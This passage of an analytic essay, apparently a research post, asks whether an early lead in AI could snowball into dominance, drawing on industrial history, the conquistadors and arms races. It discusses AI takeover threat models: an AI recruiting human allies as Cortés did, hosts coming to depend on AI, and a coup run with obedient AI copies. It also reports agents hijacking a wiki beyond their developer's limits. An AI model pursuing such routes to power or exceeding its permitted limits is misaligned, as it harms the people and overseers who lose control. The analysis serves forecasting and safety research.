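| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

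In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Larger teams could be passive. In the computing task, 66 percent of Sonnet 5 agents did something in teams of four, but only 10 percent did in teams of sixteen. Simple remedies again helped, although they differed from task to task. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's.

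Both studies are evidence against the assumption that copies of a model will automatically act as one. They give much less evidence about whether AI teams would coordinate better or worse than human opponents, because they compared the teams only with single AI agents, not with groups of people. Psychologists described diffusion of responsibility in people long before anyone found it in AI, and human organisations suffer from it too.

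The sepsis results also don't mean that the teams were incompetent. Programs that missed more patients usually cost less, so teams that did worse on one goal usually did better on the other. Paliskara and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which AI teams running consulting and software firms were more effective than single agents, though less aligned with their developers' intentions. They also note that OpenAI used many agents working together to produce its Navier–Stokes result in mathematics.

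A would-be leader can use these remedies too. If putting one agent in charge fixes a team's problems, a company can do that, and so can an AI that wants its copies to work together. The experiments don't show whether copies would stay loyal to a common cause in a conflict with people, or whether some would report the others.

### A country and its companies

A country is more unified than Europe was, but its companies have interests of their own. Davidson pointed out to Kokotajlo that American AI companies might compete for German customers. His Forethought essay describes how a German manufacturer could use American AI to show its workers how to build better robots in an existing factory. The AI company would earn money, but the factory, the robots and much of the know-how would be in Germany. Because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, Davidson expects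 most manufacturing with advanced AI to take place abroad too.

To prevent copying, the US government would therefore have to block sales that make Americans richer, and those customers might buy from Chinese companies instead. Davidson thinks the US is not currently coordinated enough to do this, and that many Americans would dislike shutting out other democracies.

One exception he considers is a coup in which a small group seizes power and uses obedient AIs to run the government and much of the economy. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or pursue their own ends, as Wellesley did. With enough obedient copies, the group could do without most of them. An AI workforce could therefore make a country act as one even if the AI had no ambitions of its own.

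### A company that keeps its discoveries to itself

In the comments on Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, Paul Christiano objected that a company hoarding its discoveries would run short of money and fall behind. Companies sell access to their technology and spend the income on more research, so a company that refused to sell would have less to spend. To get more computing power than everyone else combined, it would need a large share of the world's spending, and Christiano thought only a coalition of states could manage that.

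Kokotajlo still thought outside funding could last long enough. He also doubted rivals would unite against the leader. The second- to tenth-largest countries could usually defeat the largest if they joined forces, but they rarely do. A large coalition would struggle to keep its discoveries from the leader, since one of its many members would probably leak or sell them. He expected two or three coalitions of similar strength.

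Christiano's objection is strongest when the economy is growing fast. Suppose the hoarder spends $10 billion a year and its competitors together spend $90 billion. If the competitors' revenue and spending grow tenfold in three years while the hoarder's funding stays the same, its share of total spending falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Kokotajlo came to accept that a hoarder's lead would shrink as its relative funding shrank. He suggested that a government might avoid the problem by taxing the booming economy to pay for a secret project.

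Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that a company can sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Companies sell access to closed AI models in roughly this way today. This protects some of their secrets, but customers can still learn from a model's outputs by training their own models on them (distillation).

AI companies also start small compared with the world economy. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) found in May 2026 that the leading developers did not use most of the world's AI computing power, though Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares could grow rapidly. Kokotajlo answered the point about size by arguing that Cortés started with a tiny fraction of Mexico's resources and ruled it within three years. But Cortés had local allies with their own armies, and a company would need something comparable, such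 as the support of its government.

### An AI system and its hosts

Unlike Spain or Britain, an AI system trying to act alone would have no land or army of its own. Its copies run on chips that other people own, in buildings that other people can disconnect. The owner may even compete with the company that made the AI. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing power from Google and Amazon, which develop models of their own.

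Being identical can be a weakness for copies of an AI. A developer can test the model in thousands of imaginary situations for signs that it would turn against people, whereas the Aztec emperor Moctezuma had no way to rehearse his meeting with Cortés. If one copy shows such signs, the developer has learned something about all of them.

But hosts do not always keep control. Paliskara and colleagues mention a group of OpenAI agents that hijacked a German wiki in the spring of 2026, which the public learned about only in September. Taking over a website is far easier than holding territory against people who want it back, but the agents did get past the limits their developer had set.

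Hosts can also come to depend on their guests. In 1798 the Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled a large state in southern India, agreed to disband his French-trained troops and pay for a force under the East India Company's command. He kept his throne but relied on the company for his defence, and within two years he had given up control of his foreign policy. A government or company that let AI run its data centres, write its software and guard its networks could end up in a similar position. It could still turn the AI off, but doing so might shut down much of what it needed to function.

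## What changes when centuries become months?

Speeding up history changes the outcome only if some things speed up more than others. If inventors, factories, spies, diplomats and armies had all worked a hundred times faster in the nineteenth century, Britain would still have taken the lead, and Germany and the United States would still have caught up, but the whole contest would have been over in a year.

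### When everything speeds up together

A short lead is worth as much as a long one if growth is fast enough. If two economies follow the same path at a steady growth rate, the leader's output divided by the follower's is:

ratio = (1 + g)^T

If output grows 1 percent a year, a 50-year lead makes the leader's output 1.01^50, or about 1.65, times the follower's. If output instead grew tenfold every year, a lead of only three months would make it 10^0.25, or about 1.78, times the follower's.

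Tenfold growth in a year is an extreme assumption, but the top of Christiano's "10x-100x faster" range roughly implies it. *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (Rinehart 2026) puts British growth in its strongest years at 2.3 percent a year, about the same as American growth since 2000. If ten such years were compressed into one, the economy would grow about 25 percent in that year. If a hundred were, it would grow nearly tenfold (1.023^100).

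We can't predict from either ratio who would win a war. In Maddison's figures, China's output in 1820 was about six times Britain's, but Britain won the first Opium War two decades later. Today the American economy is roughly fifteen times the size of Russia's and perhaps a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot dictate to either, because both have nuclear weapons.

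The same ratio can also accompany very different gaps in technology. Infantry in 1850 mostly carried muzzle-loading muskets, while infantry in 1900 had magazine rifles and machine guns, so a 50-year lead gave an army a far greater advantage on the battlefield than 1.65 to 1. A company with 1.78 times its rival's computing power might just run 1.78 times as many copies of a similar model, or it might train a model that can do something its rival's cannot, which would matter much more.

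### Does the lead needed for dominance shrink too?

In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo avoids this problem by comparing military strength directly. He uses the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 90 percent of the time. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910, and that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier.

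He then uses Christiano's slogan to argue that if history runs ten to a hundred times faster, the 30-year lead that would once have been enough shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years. He later accepted that a lead in time would be hard to keep during such an acceleration, but how large a lead would be enough is a separate question.

Kokotajlo's evidence comes mainly from ships and aircraft. He writes that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. By obsolete he means that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. Planes built 30 years later than their opponents, he writes, would be limited only by how much ammunition they could carry. He says he is "no historian" but is fairly confident of the general claim.

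The early ironclads fit it quite well. In March 1862, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two wooden warships in an afternoon. The next morning a Union ironclad, the *Monitor*, fought it to a draw. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Kokotajlo also mentions, fits less well. It entered service in 1906 with ten heavy guns, when most battleships had four, so it could match two or three of them but hardly a whole fleet. A jet fighter of 1948 could fly about five times as fast as a biplane of 1918. But progress then slowed, and the US Air Force still flies versions of the F-15, which entered service in 1976.

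The bigger difficulty is that Kokotajlo's examples compare military forces that had already been built. By 1939, Germany had designed better weapons than anyone had in 1910, built the factories, produced the weapons and trained people to use them. A lead of 0.3 years is equivalent to that 29-year gap only if construction, production and training speed up as much as research does.

Suppose a navy needs ten years to replace its fleet with a new type of ship. The table shows how much of its fleet the leading navy could replace before its rival had the design and could start building.

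| What speeds up | Leader's head start | Time to replace a fleet | Share replaced during the head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 years | 10 years | All of it, three times over |
| Research and construction, both 100 times | 3.6 months | 5 weeks | All of it, three times over |
| Research 100 times, construction 10 times | 3.6 months | 1 year | 30% |
| Research 100 times, construction not at all | 3.6 months | 10 years | 3% |

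Kokotajlo's conjecture holds in the second row and gets weaker in the rows below. A few ships from thirty years in the future could still win battles, as the *Virginia* did. But they could not be everywhere at once, and the leader would have only a few months to use them.

The first atomic bombs had the same limitation. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, and still needed four more years to test a bomb of its own. That supports his view that a lead of a few years can survive espionage. But the United States had only about ten bombs in 1946, and its four-year monopoly did not let it dominate the Soviet Union. Kokotajlo could fairly reply that four years is much less than thirty.

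The conjecture is stronger for weapons that don't have to be manufactured. A company or an AI system that found a way to break into its rivals' computers could use it everywhere within hours.

Even if everything did speed up equally, a short lead might not be enough. Kokotajlo imagines a leading project whose one-year lead narrows to six months, and he equates this with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But with his range of accelerations, ten to a hundredfold, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead needs at least a sixtyfold acceleration to meet his 30-year threshold, so it would fall short in much of that range.

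### What may not speed up

Several things that a leader or its rivals might depend on could remain slow even if AI did the research:

- **Chip plants.** These usually take several years to build and equip, even when the company already knows how to make the chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.
- **Mines.** Companies often need more than ten years to get from discovering a deposit to producing metal from it.
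- **Power grids.** New high-voltage lines need land, permits and transformers, and can also take a decade.
- **Experiments.** Researchers testing a drug have to wait for patients to get better or worse, and those testing a new alloy may have to wait for it to corrode.
- **Laws.** Legislators need time to read a bill, argue about it and vote, and courts need time to hear challenges.
- **Alliances.** Governments have to decide whether they trust one another, which usually depends on how each has behaved over several years.

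One slow step can cancel most of the benefit of speeding up the others. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December, after large trials. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved a few days out of eleven months.

Some slow steps can be shortened, however. Eleven months was extraordinarily quick for a vaccine. Companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally do one after another, and governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, but the volunteers' immune systems still took as long as usual to respond. A leader in a hurry could similarly remove much of the waiting in its own projects, but not all of it.

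Slow construction protects the rest of the world only if the leader needs to build something. If it needs a million robots, its rivals can watch the factories go up and respond. If it can do enough damage with software, it doesn't need the robots, and most of the remaining delays fall on the defenders, who still have to pass laws, agree on a joint response and replace vulnerable equipment.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is worried about this second problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he called for slower improvement in AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately. Each company and country is also under pressure not to slow down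 alone. Building the missing tools would require international negotiations, which are among the things AI is least likely to speed up.

### How long defenders take to react

China and Japan both had decades to respond to Western military power. The Qing government lost its first war with Britain in 1842 but did not begin a sustained programme of building modern arsenals and shipyards until about 1861, after British and French troops had occupied Beijing. In Japan, the reforming Meiji government was established in 1868, fifteen years after an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived. By 1895 Japan was strong enough to defeat China.

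The table shows how quickly each would have had to act if the threat had developed ten or a hundred times faster.

| Response | Time it took | Threat 10 times faster | Threat 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: from first defeat to a rearmament programme | 19 years | 23 months | 10 weeks |
| Japan: from Perry's arrival to a reforming government | 15 years | 18 months | 8 weeks |
| Japan: from Perry's arrival to victory over China | 42 years | 4 years | 5 months |

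Governments can do some things in eight weeks. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. But spending money is much easier than reorganising an army or a state. Japan's reformers had to overthrow their own government first, and the Qing court spent much of the 1850s fighting a civil war. If a threat advanced a hundred times faster and the response still took fifteen years, the threat would make 1,500 years of ordinary progress before the response was ready.

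A defender might therefore try to slow the threat down. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by about six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The next day, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, used its forecasting model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research and development continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

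It expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop the next one.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period achieves more than postponing one training run because it applies again to every new AI model. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The estimates for the longer waiting period also assume, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

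The Asian dates measure how long a response took, while these estimates measure how much time a response would gain. The comparison is not very encouraging. A government that could manage something as large as Japan's change of regime in eight weeks would need about the whole delay produced by a 60-to-90-day waiting period. A six-week training delay would give it only a few days. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so the AI Futures Project wants an international agreement.

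### Is the Industrial Revolution a precedent for explosive growth?

Months matter this much only if AI makes progress enormously faster. People who expect that often point out that progress has sped up enormously before. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, gives the usual figures for Britain, where income per head grew by about 0.07 percent a year between 1252 and 1652 and by about 1.02 percent a year between 1850 and 1913. Growth became roughly fifteen times faster. If somebody in 1700 would have been wrong to dismiss this as absurd, perhaps we should not dismiss another tenfold acceleration today.

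Clancy thinks the comparison is misleading because ten times a tiny number is still small. Ten times 0.07 percent is only 0.7 percent, and individual years with growth that high were fairly common at the start of the Industrial Revolution, so people already had some experience of it. Ten times a modern growth rate of 2 percent is 20 percent, which countries hardly ever reach even for one year.

Clancy then compares the acceleration with the standard deviation of growth, the usual measure of how much growth varies from year to year. If growth typically strays 5 percentage points from its average, for example, a lasting rise of 1 point is a fifth of a standard deviation. He calculates how large the Industrial Revolution was on this scale and applies a jump of the same size to the richest economies today. Their growth would rise to about 2.8 percent a year, well above the present rate but far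 below 20 percent.

This is a good answer to people who treat the multiple of fifteen as a precedent in itself, but it is less convincing as a forecast, because a single good year is very different from a permanent change in the growth rate. Over 400 years, growth of 0.07 percent a year raises income by about a third, while growth of 1.02 percent raises it nearly sixtyfold. Annual swings before 1650 also depended heavily on harvests and plague, and it isn't obvious why these should determine how much AI can accelerate growth.

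The cause of the first acceleration matters more than how large it looks on either scale. *Explosive growth from substitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes it to technologies that let people use less land, which had until then limited production. Coal, for instance, could replace firewood without taking up forest land. The post argues that this substitution alone could have produced the takeoff. AI might similarly reduce the need for labour, which is harder to expand than machinery. If it did, the limit on growth would be how fast machines can make more machines, and 2.8 percent would be far too low. But the post concedes that current data reveal little about how close this is.

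Other economists expect something in between. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 percent. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but doubt that it will affect GDP so quickly. They are replying to forecasts such as Amodei's 10 to 15 percent a year, and to Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas's advice to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. They add that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

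The faster output grows, the more a short lead matters. If output grows tenfold each year, a leader three months ahead produces 1.78 times as much as its rival. At Clancy's 2.8 percent a year, the same leader produces less than 1 percent more than its rival, and would need a lead of about 21 years to produce 1.78 times as much.

### Institutions and the industrial explosion

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. They don't regard such obstacles as permanent, and ask whether regulators could redesign the process, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer simulations. They think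 institutions need to undergo serious reform and still provide stability.

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, makes the case for an industrial explosion, in which AI-run machines rapidly build more machines. He discussed it with Moorhouse in the episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). A reader who reposted the episode to the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

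In his 2025 exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo gave a more than 5 percent but less than 50 percent chance that superintelligent AI could go from a data centre to working nanotechnology in under three months. The AI would work out the theory first, then pay thousands of existing laboratories to run only the experiments it needed. Davidson agreed that this deserved more than 5 percent, but expected companies such as ASML to be a serious obstacle. Kokotajlo suggested that the AI could buy ASML, steal its data, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the AI's owner instead. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because such companies keep some of their knowledge on computers without an internet connection and some only in their employees' heads. Going to the suppliers would still take many months, because ASML's factories contain many years of those suppliers' output.

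They disagree partly about whether the leader needs other people's cooperation. The obstacles Kapoor and colleagues describe are strongest for a company that wants to sell a product to the public. A drug maker cannot skip clinical trials, but a government building weapons in secret can ignore many ordinary rules, and so can an AI system that is willing to break the law. Even with wartime powers and an enormous budget, the Manhattan Project took about three years to build huge industrial plants and a working bomb, which was very fast for an institution.

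An industrial explosion could also begin inside an economy that seems to be changing slowly. Suppose AI-run factories produce 1 percent of a country's output and double their output every year, while everything else grows at 2 percent. National growth would be about 3 percent in the first year, 4 percent in the second, 6 percent in the third, 9 percent in the fourth and 15 percent in the fifth. Growth in the first two years would fit Moll and Imas's forecast. A government waiting for 10 percent growth would not see it until the fifth year, when the factories' output had already grown sixteenfold.

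## How much can one famous winner prove?

People cite sixteenth-century England in arguments about AI only because it later became more than a middling exporter of wool. Choosing a case for how it turned out is called selection on the outcome. It makes whatever the winner had look like the reason it won, even though losers that nobody examined may have had the same thing.

### How choosing winners misleads

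In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes tested the theory that controlling workers helps a poor country grow. Many scholars had drawn this conclusion from Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew quickly while their governments kept workers under tight control. Geddes scored developing countries' control of workers from 1 (free unions and regular strikes) to 4 (banned or state-run unions, no real right to strike, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982.

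| Countries compared | Share of the variation in growth that labour repression accounts for |
|---|---|
| East Asia only | 56% |
| Developing countries in general | 7% |
| Developing countries at least as advanced as South Korea | 1% |

If anything, the more repressive countries in the broad sample grew slightly more slowly. A specialist might choose the East Asian sample for its location, but it was misleading because choosing East Asia also meant choosing success. East Asian countries grew by 5.2 percent a year on average, compared with 1.0 percent for African countries. A study confined to Western Europe has the same weakness.

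Geddes also looked at Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, which rests mainly on France, Russia and China. Skocpol argued that foreign military threats set off the crises that led to revolution. Geddes found nine Latin American countries with roughly the social structure the theory requires, and eight cases where one of them lost a war and territory or was invaded. Revolution followed within twenty years only once, in Bolivia. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without losing a war first.

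Geddes does not think these rough tests refute either theory. She thinks studies of winners are good for finding possible causes and working out in detail how they operate, but researchers then have to test those causes on cases chosen in another way. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, discusses why the problem matters even to researchers who do not care whether their findings apply elsewhere, such as a historian who only wants to explain Britain. One reason is that a feature of Britain explains little if a dozen countries that stayed poor had it too.

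The year a story ends can also mislead. The economist Albert Hirschman ended a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, when the rate had fallen from 84 percent to 10 percent in six years. He suggested that the country's rival interest groups would learn in time that pushing up prices was futile, but by the mid-1970s Chile had hyperinflation. Goldstone points out that a history of England ending in 1650 would show no sustained growth, since income per head had not changed for two and a half centuries. A history ending in 1913 would show Britain ruling a quarter of the world, while one ending today would show it as one rich country among many, with China's economy about five times as large.

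### Twenty leads and one winner

We can work out how much Europe's success should change our minds. Suppose there were 20 early leads in history roughly like Europe's, and compare the view that such a lead snowballs into dominance half the time with the view that it does so only 5 percent of the time.

All we know at this point is that there was at least one big winner. The chance of that is:

- on the first view, 1 − 0.5²⁰, which is almost exactly 1;
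- on the second view, 1 − 0.95²⁰, which is about 0.64.

The existence of a winner therefore favours the first view by 1 to 0.64, or about 1.6 to 1. Someone who started out thinking the two views were equally likely should now give the first a 61 percent probability.

If we had drawn one of the 20 leads at random and it had turned out to be a winner, that would be much stronger evidence for the first view. The chance of drawing a winner is 0.5 on the first view and 0.05 on the second, so the result would favour the first by 10 to 1 and raise its probability from 50 percent to 91 percent. This calculation doesn't apply to Western Europe, because it wasn't drawn at random.

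The strength of this evidence also depends on the number of leads. If there were only 5, the existence of a winner would favour the first view by about 4.3 to 1. If there were 100, it would barely favour either view, since a winner would be nearly certain under both.

Learning about the losers would help far more. If we found that the other 19 leads had all faded, the evidence would favour the second view by nearly 20,000 to 1, because the chance of exactly one winner in 20 is about 0.00002 on the first view and 0.38 on the second. These figures treat the leads as independent, but real leads are not, because countries copy and fight one another. Still, anyone who wants a base rate should spend much more time on the losers than on Britain.

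### Leads that faded

Here are five of the better-known leads that did not end in dominance.

| Leader | What it led in | What ended the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Abbasid caliphate, from 750 | Science, paper-making, irrigated farming and long-distance trade, centred on Baghdad | Civil wars and breakaway provinces from the ninth century; the Mongols sacked Baghdad in 1258 |
| Song China, 960–1279 | Iron production, printing, gunpowder weapons and paper money | Invaders from Manchuria took the capital, Kaifeng, in 1127; the Mongols conquered the south by 1279 |
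| Venice, about 1200–1600 | Mediterranean shipping and the European end of the spice trade | Wars with the Ottomans; Portuguese and later Dutch and English ships carried spices round Africa |
| Portugal, about 1500–1600 | Armed ocean-going ships and knowledge of the sea route to Asia | The Dutch learned the route in the 1590s and had captured many of Portugal's Asian ports by 1663 |
| Dutch Republic, about 1580–1700 | Income per head, shipping and finance | Productivity stopped growing; England and France, both much larger, fought it and restricted its trade |

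Of these leads, Portugal's came closest to resting on secret knowledge. Portugal had the sea route to Asia almost to itself for nearly a century. Then Jan Huygen van Linschoten, a Dutchman who had worked for the archbishop of Portuguese Goa, published Portuguese sailing directions in 1595, the year the first Dutch fleet left for Asia. Portugal had just over a million people and could not hold its ports against a richer rival that knew the route.

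The Dutch lead weakened partly for internal reasons. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, argues that many societies before the industrial age had spurts of real growth, or "efflorescences", in which population, living standards and technology all rose together. His examples include Holland, medieval Europe and Qing China. His later article on dating the Great Divergence adds classical Athens, Rome under the Antonine emperors, Song China, the Baghdad caliphate and Renaissance Italy. In each case, a cluster of inventions raised output for a few decades as people adopted them. Once everyone who could use the inventions was using them, the large gains ended, and population growth absorbed any further growth.

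Holland is a particularly clear example of this. Better ships, windmills, drainage and farming helped raise its income per head by 56 percent between the 1540s and the 1590s, and total output quadrupled in the century to 1640. Output then hardly grew for more than a hundred years, and in 1800–07 income per head was only 4.4 percent higher than in the 1590s. That last figure is too exact, since *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts* warns that the margins of error are too large for very precise comparisons between single years, and calls Goldstone's use of ten-year averages only slightly more careful. But even if the figure is off by several percent, income per head grew far too little over those two centuries to count as snowballing.

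Broadberry objects that Goldstone uses one name for two different patterns. He thinks that Britain and Holland kept their gains. In China, growth under the Song and the Ming later reversed, and incomes fell steeply under the Qing. Broadberry argues that if societies had usually kept their gains, incomes would have trended upwards through most of history, which they did not.

Geddes asks for this kind of comparison. The losers had bursts of invention too, but Britain lost unusually little ground between bursts. Somebody who studied only Britain might conclude that it won because of a burst of invention. Someone applying this to AI would care less about how fast a developer improved in its best year than about whether it kept its position in its bad years.

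However, the list of five can't supply a base rate. Historians remember these places as golden ages, so the list leaves out leads that faded before anybody noticed them. Also, if Western Europe as a whole is the contestant, then the three European cases, Venice, Portugal and the Dutch Republic, were stages in the winner's rise rather than failures. Broadberry's series for the richest part of Europe uses Italy until 1540, the Netherlands until 1800 and Britain after that, so leadership changed twice while the region stayed ahead.

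### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo has another historical argument, which does not depend on a lead growing. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three small European forces that overpowered much larger opponents in the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés entered it as a guest, took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him. When the city rebelled the next year, he had to fight his way out and lost many of his men. He returned in 1521 and took the city with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.

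Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and at the end of a civil war. He promised the emperor a peaceful meeting, ambushed him there and ruled through him for months before killing him. Pizarro then ruled through other Incas. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital.

Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. In 1506 he helped plan the capture of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, but this overstates his success. He attacked Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, that year and failed, and merchants went on shipping spices through the Red Sea to Egypt and on to Venice. But he captured Goa and Malacca against larger forces, some of which had more cannons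 than he did.

Kokotajlo was answering people who thought an AI could take over the world only if it became stronger than everybody else combined. He infers that a small force with somewhat better technology and cunning can sometimes win, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place it is attacking, and quarrels in its own ranks. He thinks the invaders' cunning came largely from experience. Pizarro could copy what had worked in Mexico, while the Incas had never heard what happened there.

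A few months later, in the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a process of getting people to obey you. The conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies and uses them in the next, larger fight. An AI might do the same by advising one side in a human conflict. If that side won by following its advice, people might end up taking orders from the AI.

### Failed expeditions

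Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had picked his cases because they succeeded. He replied that three such conquerors from one small region within thirty years could hardly be a coincidence. He had also predicted a third when he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro, and he then found Albuquerque, whom he had never heard of.

The prediction is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who looks for another successful conqueror will find one if there is one, however many others failed. To test the theory, he would have had to list the period's expeditions before checking how they turned out.

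When someone at the talk asked him about failures, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and starved or otherwise died. That would give two great successes in 8 to 14 attempts, a success rate of 14 to 25 percent, leaving aside many smaller conquests. He added that no other empires in the Americas were as large as those two, so the failed parties had nothing comparable to seize.

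Some of the failures still don't fit his explanation well. Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, so he had the experience that Kokotajlo stresses. In 1539 he took more than 600 men and over 200 horses into what is now the south-eastern United States. He died there, and about half of his men got out in 1543, having conquered nothing. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom only four reached Mexico. In 1521, while Cortés was besieging Tenochtitlan, a Chinese fleet drove Portuguese ships away from the coast near Guangzhou. The Portuguese never came close to conquering China, which was a larger prize than Mexico and Peru together.

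These cases suggest that the invaders needed a victim with a central ruler they could capture and many subjects who resented him. The Aztecs and the Incas had both. De Soto met many separate chiefdoms, so capturing one chief gave him control of only that chief's people.

### Disease and local allies

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, told Kokotajlo that he had given disease too little weight. Smallpox killed a large part of the population in both the Aztec and Inca empires, and in Peru it had killed the previous emperor and helped start the civil war before Pizarro arrived. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better weapons than the Aztecs. Africans were already used to Old World diseases, whereas Europeans fell ill in Africa.

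Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had no help from disease. He also argued that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90 percent, they would still have been vastly stronger on paper than the invaders. If Cortés was outnumbered 10,000 to one, a loss that size would still have left him outnumbered 1,000 to one. Barnett objected that a state that loses most of its people also loses its generals, its officials and its ability to give orders, so it may lose nearly all of its strength.

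The timing supports Kokotajlo in Mexico, where Cortés had captured the emperor and won his most important allies before smallpox arrived, but it supports Barnett in Peru. The Portuguese case is weaker support than Kokotajlo suggests, because both conquests that produced empires involved epidemics, while the Portuguese had no epidemic to help them and gained a chain of ports. He answers that the Portuguese advantage was mainly at sea, so we should expect ports. For a while he limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that qualification after reading three histories of the conquests.

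The other objection is that the Spaniards did not do most of the fighting. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 99% of the soldiers on Cortés's side in 1521 were local. Readers of the talk pointed out that the peoples of Mexico were often enemies, and that some sought out the Spaniards as allies against the Aztecs. To Tlaxcala, the most important of these allies, this was a local war in which some useful foreigners took part. The Spaniards also left most local rulers and tribute systems in place for years afterwards.

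This changes the description of what happened more than it changes the danger. The Tlaxcalans won the war and still became Spanish subjects, though favoured ones. Kokotajlo argues that an AI could recruit people in the same way, and that they might discover too late that the AI had gained most from the alliance.

### Seizing and compounding

None of this is snowballing in technology or wealth. Spanish weapons were about the same in 1521 as in 1519, while the Aztecs got better at fighting against them. Cortés's coalition grew from 500 people to perhaps 100,000 or more in two years, and each success made the next recruits easier to win. But Cortés took over existing soldiers, food and tribute from others, whereas a snowballing AI developer would produce things that nobody had before.

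This kind of growth stops when there is nobody left to recruit, or when the empire becomes too big to hold together. One reader of the talk estimated that the largest premodern empires reached about 60 million people and rarely grew beyond that. The Mongol empire reached about 110 million and split within a generation.

The conquests did not start a snowball at home either, since Spanish incomes stagnated despite the silver Spain took from Mexico and Peru.

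A forecaster therefore has to consider separately whether a leader could seize power and whether its lead would grow. Fast copying among rivals would stop a lead from growing, but it would not have protected Tenochtitlan, because Cortés needed his advantage for only two years and didn't need it to grow. The conquistadors' victories also don't show whether a company that is six months ahead will soon be a year ahead.

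### Which cases belong on the list?

AI developers may have less in common with Song China or Cortés than with the organisations that raced to build the first atomic bombs and satellites. Bostrom examined such races in his book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a set of reading-group notes on the book, summarises his finding that the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. The dates of some famous races show how much the gap can vary.

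| Achievement | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |
| Atomic bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| People on the Moon | United States, July 1969 | No other country yet | More than 50 years |

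The United States' lead in landing people on the Moon was the longest on the list, though it mattered least. Other countries could have spent the money to follow, but they had better uses for it.

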